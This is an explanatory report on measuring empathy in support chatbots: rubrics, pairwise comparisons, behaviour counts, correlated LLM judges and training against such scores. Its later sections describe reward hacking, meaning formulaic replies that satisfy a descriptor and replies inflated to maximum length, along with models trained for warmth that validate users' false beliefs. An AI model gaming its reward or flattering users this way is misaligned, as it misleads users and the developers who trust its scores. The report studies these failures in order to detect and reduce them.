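The worst score is more sensitive to rater error than an average, especially in long conversations. If raters wrongly give a bad score to 5% of replies, a conversation with three replies has a 14% chance of at least one such mistake, and a conversation with ten replies has a 40% chance. A second rater should therefore check the worst reply before it counts against the chatbot, and comparisons should use conversations of similar length.

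### Steps of unequal size

Averaging rubric scores treats every one-point step as equally valuable, but the steps in the empathy rubric may not be. A response moves from 2 to 3 by naming a feeling instead of using a stock phrase, and from 4 to 5 by adding a tentative guess. Users might care far more about the named feeling.

The assumption can decide which of two chatbots wins. In this example, each has four scored replies, and the last column treats the step from 2 to 3 as three times the size of the others:

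| | Scores | Average | Average with a larger step from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Chatbot B | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

Chatbot B wins if all the steps are equal, and chatbot A wins if they aren't, although no rater has changed a score.

The team can avoid the assumption by reporting the share of replies at or above each level. All of A's replies reach a 3 but none reach a 4, while half of B's reach both levels. If one chatbot had the larger share at every level, it would win whatever the steps were worth. Neither does here, so the team has to choose between avoiding stock phrases and producing a larger number of excellent replies. It's better to make that choice openly than to settle it by default with an average. The drawback is that the team has to report four percentages instead of one number, and sometimes there is no clear winner.

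Quadratically weighted kappa and the ICC assume that score levels are evenly spaced, so they count a disagreement between 1 and 2 as equal to one between 4 and 5. The many-facet Rasch model doesn't need this assumption, because it estimates a separate threshold for each level. However, these thresholds measure how hard a level is to reach, not how much it matters to the user.

Averaging across dimensions can hide even more. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score 49 models as emotional companions on nine ten-point scales. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of the nine scales fell by only 0.32. With nine equally weighted scales, a 2.44-point fall on one lowers the average by only 0.27. A team that looked only at the overall score would have seen a slight dip, and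 could have released a chatbot that was much quicker to give unsolicited advice.

### The same score for opposite reasons

Even a single score on a single dimension can cover very different replies. Both of these get a 3 on the empathy rubric:

- "That must be really disappointing."
- "That must be really disappointing. Your partner has clearly lost interest."

The first reply doesn't address the details the user gave. The second states as fact something the chatbot can't know, and the rubric gives no credit for that. Both replies get the same score, so developers can't tell from it whether the chatbot needs to respond to more of what the user said or stop presenting guesses as fact.

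Scoring each dimension separately recovers some of what a single score leaves out. Users in the *SENSE-7* study rated 2,324 replies on all seven dimensions, and mostly gave a reply similar ratings on each. For about one reply in 12, though, they chose "poor" or worse on one dimension and "good" or better on another. An average would describe most of the replies fairly but would be quite wrong about these.

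Besides scoring more dimensions, raters can recover this information by comparing two replies, counting specific behaviours, or writing down what they thought.

#### Comparing two replies

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, relies on comparisons. It uses 300 conversations that stop just before the supporter's next message. Human volunteers and 16 models wrote possible endings, and human raters saw two endings and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. The raters had no rubric, so they could respond to anything in the text, including qualities nobody had thought to define.

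The human raters, who had no rubric, agreed with one another on 79.5% of comparisons. The LLM judges, which had one, agreed with the human raters on 78.7%. When the human raters had no clear favourite and the LLM judges' scores were mixed, their agreement fell to 61.3%, though cases selected that way will almost inevitably show low agreement. The kind of mistake the LLM judges made is more informative than that figure. When they disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that could have fitted any conversation, such as an apology followed by "That sounds really tough", which would score a 2 on the job-seeker's rubric.

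The weakness of comparisons is that they have no fixed level. *HEART* converts them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If chatbot A has a strength of 2 and chatbot B has a strength of 1, raters should prefer A two-thirds of the time. Strengths of 200 and 100 give the same prediction, so the comparisons can't show whether both chatbots are excellent or both are terrible. Comparisons also require more judgments than scoring when there are many chatbots. Comparing every pair of ten replies to one message takes 45 judgments, while scoring each reply once takes ten. *HEART* collected 42,000 judgments.

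#### Counting behaviours

Counting behaviours shows what a chatbot does and how often. In 2023, Finch, Finch and Choi published ABC-Eval, in which annotators mark whether each reply shows particular behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier statement or ignoring the user, to produce a rate for each behaviour. They found that these rates measured separate aspects of a conversation better than rating scales or comparisons did.

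Chatbots make fewer of those basic errors now, and later studies count problems of style and timing instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues counted how often models gave unsolicited advice, and found that GPT-5 gave it about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. That is easier to act on than a fall of 2.44 points. Across 50 models, however, the count correlated at only −0.34 with the judge's score for holding back advice. The two should measure nearly the same thing, so at least one of them must be missing a lot.

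Counts can also reveal a pattern that is invisible in any single reply. *HEART* sorted supporters' messages into 15 strategies, such as reflective listening and reframing. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for human supporters and between 71 and 80 points for the model families, because the models relied heavily on a few strategies such as reassurance. Each reassuring message might deserve a good score by itself.

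A count doesn't reflect how well the chatbot did something. "How are you feeling?" and a perceptive question about the partner's silence both count as one question. Counting also requires defining each behaviour precisely enough for annotators to agree on it, which takes much the same work as writing descriptors.

#### Written comments

Comments can reveal a problem that no dimension covers. One participant in the *SENSE-7* study told a chatbot about the guilt and heartbreak of suing a sister. The chatbot said it could not help and recommended a mental health professional or a trusted person. The participant accepted the recommendation but objected to where it came in the reply: "that's not how you lead." From a low score alone, developers would have known that the reply was bad, but they might have removed the referral when they only needed to put some sympathy before it.

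The main drawback of comments is the time it takes to read and sort them. *HEART* mapped raters' reasons to a list of themes, such as naming a feeling or offering a manageable next step. When people and LLM judges preferred the same reply, they matched on 68% of the themes. That figure counts themes neither mentioned as matches, so it probably exaggerates how similar their reasons were. Comments are also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because participants in the *SENSE-7* study could skip them, and people are more likely to write when something has surprised or annoyed them.

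The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | How far a reply meets a written standard | Anything the descriptors don't mention | Writing descriptors and training raters |
| Comparison | Which reply people prefer, for any reason | Whether either reply is good enough | Many judgments |
| Behaviour count | How often a chatbot does something | How well it does it | A precise definition of each behaviour |
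| Written comment | Problems that nobody anticipated | How common those problems are | Reading and sorting |

### Whether agreement between models can replace agreement between people

All four methods still depend on people, who often disagree. Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that this makes human ratings a poor foundation. They take a correlation of about 0.45 as the most that human raters reach on this kind of quality, and in May 2026 they proposed certifying a rubric without human ratings. It has to pass three tests:

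1. LLM judges from different companies agree on how the models rank.
2. The main findings hold up with judges other than the one that produced them.
3. The scores reproduce a known ordering of models by capability across a gap of 17 months.

Their own rubric did fairly well. Together, the scores of five judges from different model families had an internal consistency of 0.91, although the correlations for individual judges were only 0.47 to 0.63. On 74 real support conversations between people, the main judge's scores correlated with those of three other judges at 0.75 to 0.85.

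Participants also rated the same conversations, and the results were much worse. The judges' combined scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Many participants had given the same high score, which distorts that statistic. Kendall's tau, which handles ties better, was only 0.15. Tau is usually lower than a rank correlation, but a correlation of 0.40 would typically correspond to a tau of around 0.27, so the statistics' different scales explain only part of the gap. Huang, Liu and colleagues report this openly and say that their tests don't replace a human pilot with the same rubric.

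Models in *HEART* also agreed with one another more often than with people, on 85.9% of comparisons versus 78.7%. Models can agree because they all recognise good support or because they share a habit, such as favouring warm phrases. Measuring how often they make the same mistakes helps distinguish these explanations.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

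effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the same task was 5.8.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If their errors were independent, nine models this accurate would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and the best model beat the panel on two other sets of questions.

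*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training shared more errors than different models did on average, so mixing model families helps. But even a mixed panel is worth far fewer independent votes than it has members.

These experiments mostly used tasks with a majority answer to check against, so the results may not hold for empathy. Some of the models' "errors" could also be defensible readings that only a minority of people share. But that would be a problem for the certification proposal too, because judges that share a minority reading will agree with one another and disagree with most users.

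The procedure for adding new dimensions has the same weakness. Huang, Liu and colleagues start from a set of handwritten dimensions and let an LLM propose others. A program keeps a change only if it raises the product of four numbers: how well the rubric separates models, how stable its scores are, how well it works on new scenarios, and how little its dimensions overlap. None of these depends on what people think of the replies. A dimension that only counted the words in a reply would probably do well on all four, even though word count doesn't measure support.

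Low agreement between individuals is also less of an obstacle than it seems. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of

(10 × 0.45) / (1 + 9 × 0.45) = 0.89

A team can get a stable human average by paying for more raters, but it also needs to check the spread, since an average of 3 can consist of 1s and 5s. Adding raters doesn't work for the recipient's own opinion, because each conversation has only one recipient, so the team has to average over many conversations instead.

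Replication across judges is still a useful minimum requirement. When Huang, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked, its score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points with their main judge, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 with two judges from other companies. All three judges detected an improvement, but a team that had used only the first would have thought it was about twice as large as the other two found. If a second judge had found no improvement, the team would have had good reason to doubt the first.

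### Why keep the rubric

Although a rubric score leaves out a lot, the rubric is worth keeping alongside comparisons and comments, partly because it attaches a standard reason to each score. A developer who sees a 2 for empathy knows that the reply expressed sympathy without naming a feeling. Comments often give richer reasons, but somebody has to sort them before a team can see that, for example, half of all low scores have the same cause.

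A rubric also allows absolute thresholds. The job-seeker's team could refuse to release any chatbot that gets a 4 or 5 for dismissing emotions on more than 1% of its replies. Comparisons can't support a rule like this, because when both replies are dismissive, one of them still wins.

The third advantage of a rubric is that it makes comparison over time easier. A chatbot's Bradley–Terry rating depends on which other chatbots are in the pool, so developers have to keep old replies and pay raters to compare them with new ones. Even then, they learn only whether the new replies are better or worse. With a rubric, they can see, for example, that the share of replies naming a feeling rose from 60% to 75%, provided the check set shows no drift in the raters.

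The methods work best together. The team can score every reply with the rubric and ask people to compare a small sample of the same replies without it. The most useful cases are those where people prefer the reply with the lower score. This could easily happen with the boundary examples for the empathy scale, where "Disappointing, especially the fourth time" gets a 4 and a longer, warmer reply that mentions no details gets a 3. If most people choose the 3 and write that the other reply sounds curt, the descriptors leave out something users value. The team has to decide whether to add it to the scale, give it a separate dimension, or accept that the rubric measures attention to what the user said and not how pleasant the reply is to read.

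## What happens when systems are trained to score well

The job-seeker's team could use its scores to train a chatbot as well as to measure one, by rewarding replies that score highly. But the chatbot could learn to produce whatever earns a high score, which may be less than the team intended when it wrote the descriptor.

### How a chatbot learns to meet the descriptor

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose eight replies to the job-seeker's first message get empathy scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average is 3, so training strengthens whatever led to the two 4s and weakens whatever led to the two 2s. The chatbot gets the scores without the reasons for them. If both replies that scored 4 contain "fourth" and "must be", those words become more likely, whether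 or not they improved the replies.

A 4 for empathy requires a reply to name a feeling and tie it to a detail the user gave. After enough training, the chatbot's three replies to the job-seeker might begin like this:

- "A fourth rejection must be so disappointing."
- "Silence after a fourth rejection must be so frustrating."
- "After a fourth rejection, asking again must feel discouraging."

Each new reply meets the descriptor and scores a 4. The original replies scored 2, 4 and 3, so the average has risen from 3 to 4. But none of the new replies mentions the partner, and the user will probably have noticed the formula by the third one.

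### Repetition that the scores miss

Zhan and colleagues measured this kind of repetition. They sorted what supporters do into ten moves, such as validating, advising and questioning, and trained a model to tag them. In 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, when one reply used a move, the next reply used it again 50–56% of the time. The figure was 27% for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the models and the human supporters scored almost the same. These models are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

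The researchers then trained two small models with a reward based on more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies. The reward was a preference score, not a rubric, but a separate LLM judge scored the trained models on the six Lend an Ear dimensions. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters. The table's last column is the number of moves per reply divided by ten, which is roughly the share that would recur if the supporter picked moves at random.

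| Supporter | Words per reply | Empathy (1–5) | Moves per reply | Share of moves repeated | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 21 | 2.90 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Model before training | 75 | 3.75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Trained for quality | 205 | 4.62 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Trained for quality and breadth | 197 | 3.49 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

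Training for quality raised both the empathy score and the amount of repetition. The judge could see the earlier turns, but none of its six dimensions covers repetition. The last column suggests that the model repeated more because its replies had nearly tripled in length and contained more moves, not because it favored particular moves more strongly, though the reader would still see more repetition.

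About 60% of the gain in empathy came from one dimension, encouraging elaboration, which rose from 1.64 to 4.85. With an average that close to 5, the model must have invited the user to say more in almost every reply. This would suit the job-seeker's first message, but by the third the job-seeker has asked a question and needs an answer.

To reduce repetition, Zhan and colleagues added a reward for novelty:

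novelty = sum over the ten moves of q × ln(q / p)

p is a move's share of the previous reply and q is its share of the new one, both calculated after adding a small amount to every count so that no share is zero. Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. Repeating that mix earns 0, replacing the advice with a question earns 0.80, and replacing both with new moves earns 1.60.

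With this reward, the larger model repeated fewer moves than before training, with no loss of empathy. It still used about as many moves per reply, so the improvement doesn't come from using fewer moves. On the smaller model, however, repetition only returned to its original level of 0.51. The same tagger supplied the reward and measured the result, so an independent check would be useful. Because the formula compares each reply only with the one before it, a chatbot could earn the reward by alternating between two scripts.

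The reward for breadth, which favoured using many moves within one reply, produced a serious fault. One of the ten moves is sharing a similar experience of one's own, and the model's score for shifting the focus to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23. The job-seeker's rubric omits this dimension. That was reasonable for measuring an existing chatbot, but training can introduce new faults, and the rubric would have missed this one.

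There is slight evidence that users mind the repetition. Across 69 of the SENSE-7 conversations, people tended to be less willing to use the chatbot again when it repeated more moves (rank correlation −0.29). This was the only statistically significant result among eight tests, and it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

### What Echo-N1 gained

Zhang and colleagues used empathy judgments directly as a reward to train Echo-N1, the companion chatbot whose judge treats a 5 as almost impossible. They started with Qwen3-32B and trained it on example conversations, then used reinforcement learning. For that, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reference replies that it rated 3 out of 5, and Echo-N1 earned a point when a specially trained judge preferred its reply to the reference. On everyday chat, a second judge rewarded replies that sounded human.

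In 30 simulated conversations with people in distress, the original model never met the criteria for success, while Echo-N1 met them in 14. The training raised the model's overall score from 14.77 to 72.57, but larger models without it scored up to 90.73.

These results depend entirely on simulated users and LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced graded replies for training the empathy judge, wrote the reference replies, and scored the 30 conversations, so some of the improvement may be a better fit to Gemini's scoring. A panel of four models also preferred Echo-N1 to the original, by 75 to 52, but the panel included Gemini.

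The overall score also obscured Echo-N1's weakness in emotional support, where most conversations stayed on the negative side of the scale. Although trained for empathy, the chatbot made progress mainly in helping users understand their problems and, to a lesser extent, act on them.

### Accurate judges can make bad rewards

Zhang and colleagues also tried WorldPM, a reward model that gives each reply a single number. It picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for their own judge, which faced a harder test because it had to be right with the replies in either order. When they used WorldPM as the reward, Echo-N1's replies soon grew to the maximum length, because the better replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed this problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous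 reward with a yes/no one also delayed it, but neither change prevented it.

Something similar happened with the judge of human-likeness. A version given only the reply classified 90.6% of a set of difficult examples correctly, while a version also given the conversation classified 31.3% correctly. But training on the first version produced natural-sounding replies that ignored the conversation, so Zhang and colleagues had to use the second.

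The job-seeker's team therefore can't assume that the judge with the highest agreement in its audit will make the best reward. The audit uses replies that chatbots already write, but training pushes the chatbot toward new replies that the judge overrates. The team needs a short trial run in which people read the replies as the reward rises.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training for warmth may also damage qualities that an empathy score doesn't cover. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate than the originals and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing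 "an interesting response".

The training material contained no instruction to do any of this. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style. They require every factual detail to stay the same and the empathy to be "specific to their situation and emotions", which is close to the job-seeker's descriptor for a 4.

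Still, these models learned from rewritten examples, not from empathy scores. The instructions also called for reassurance, an informal style and the tone of a trusted friend, so the harm might come from those and not from naming a feeling accurately. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi et al., 2026) rejects the idea that empathy is to blame. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) found that prompting two models to adopt various styles, including an empathetic one, didn't lower their accuracy on exam questions. But the prompts barely changed the models' style, and the exam questions didn't involve users who wanted the model to agree with them.

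Echo-N1 also scored lower on a private test of memory, consistency and common sense after training, but the drop came before the empathy reward was introduced. Its score fell from 45.45 to 29.09 during training on example conversations, most of which were role-play. It then rose to 34.55 during training with the empathy reward, recovering about a third of the loss.

The job-seeker's rubric could reward a reply that confirms a false belief. Suppose the user writes, "Four rejections. They've obviously blacklisted me." The reply "Being blacklisted after four rejections must be infuriating" names a feeling and ties it to a detail, so it gets a 4. It also confirms a claim the chatbot has no reason to believe, which the rubric neither rewards nor penalizes.

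The team should therefore score accuracy alongside empathy, using test messages that contain false beliefs. During training, accuracy can work like the rubric's pass/fail item for safety, so an inaccurate reply gets no reward, however warm it is. Rocher and colleagues' results are a good reason to check accuracy after training, but none of these studies tested accuracy as part of an empathy reward.

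### Penalties for performed empathy

*EMPA*, which comes from the same company as Echo-N1, tries to separate real support from a show of it. Its judge rates progress and regression independently on three dimensions, so one reply can earn credit and a penalty at once. For emotional support, the points are:

| | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +1: validates a feeling the user expressed | +3: recognises a deeper feeling the user hadn't expressed |
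| Regression | −2: wrong tone, or an empty formula used for the first time | −5: judges the user's feelings, or keeps repeating a formula |

The first time a system writes "A fourth rejection must be so disappointing," it would probably earn +1. By the third version of that sentence, the judge could give +1 for validation and −5 for repetition, for a total of −4. Under the job-seeker's rubric, the same reply scores 4 each time.

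To test the method, the researchers replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases, by an average of 4.36 points. *EMPA* attributes much of the method's sensitivity to a calculation that weighs each reply by what the user needs most. But when a simpler version just added up the rubric's points, the score fell in 85.9% of cases, though by much less. The rubric therefore seems to account for most of the detection. In a third version, the average score rose by 1.65 points. The paper's text describes that version as measuring only the strength of a reply, while its table calls it an LLM judge without a rubric, so it is unclear which of the two scored the replacements higher.

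The researchers designed the replacement replies to be bad, and they didn't train a chatbot against the penalties. A detector that misses 18% of performed empathy may be fine for comparing chatbots, but it is less suitable as a reward because training tends to reinforce whatever the detector misses.

Heavy penalties may also teach a chatbot to say nothing about the user's feelings. If an attempt at validation is equally likely to score +1 or −2, it averages −0.5, while a neutral reply scores 0.

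### Keeping some checks out of training

A team can also keep a second rubric or judge that never supplies the reward. Zhan and colleagues did this for empathy, which makes their gains more convincing than Echo-N1's. But their separate judge gave the trained model 4.62 and human supporters 2.90. The model may have been more supportive, or both the judge and the reward may favour long replies that spell everything out. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so a second one is only partly independent, and it becomes less so each time the team uses it to choose between training runs.

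Another safeguard is to rewrite a level once replies converge on a formula. The job-seeker's team might notice that most replies score a 4 and that half of them contain "must be so". It could then change the descriptor:

| Version | Descriptor for a 4 |
|---|---|
| Before | Names the feeling and ties it to a detail the user gave |
| After | Names the feeling and ties it to a detail from the user's latest message, or to an earlier one that the chatbot has not yet mentioned |

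The third reply, "After a fourth rejection, asking again must feel discouraging", might still get a 4, because the user had just asked about trying again. Descriptors for single replies can't easily rule out a repeated sentence pattern, so the team would also need a score for the whole conversation. None of these studies tested rewriting the descriptors during training. The chatbot would probably learn a new formula in time, and the team would have to re-score old replies after each rewrite.

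The most direct check is to ask users, as the pilot does, whether the chatbot understood their situation. If empathy scores rise over several versions and users' answers don't, the chatbot has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without helping people more. The 69 SENSE-7 conversations come closest to testing this, but they are too few to settle much. Rewarding the chatbot for users' approval would also be risky, because the job-seeker may well prefer to hear that the rejection had nothing to do with them. The team should use approval as a check, alongside accuracy.

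### Whether a rubric is easier to repair

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, argue for keeping rubrics in training rather than rewarding whatever people prefer. A single preference score combines many judgments into one number and gives little indication of why a reply succeeded or failed, whereas people can read explicit criteria, check them one at a time and improve them. The paper also cites studies in which checklists worked better than single-score reward models.

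The job-seeker's team can trace the repeated "fourth rejection" to a particular descriptor and rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues had to audit WorldPM's training data to explain its preference for long replies. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, an explicit reward for breadth still produced a chatbot that talked about itself, but the likely cause was easy to find because the list of moves included sharing one's own experience.

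This is a good argument for rubrics, but it is more about fixing faults than preventing them. An LLM judge may also not follow the descriptors that people can read. People comparing whole conversations can mark a chatbot down for being tedious even if no descriptor covers it. No study here compared how quickly teams find and fix faults with each kind of reward. Until one does, the team could reasonably train on the rubric, then have people compare conversations from before and after training without using the rubric.
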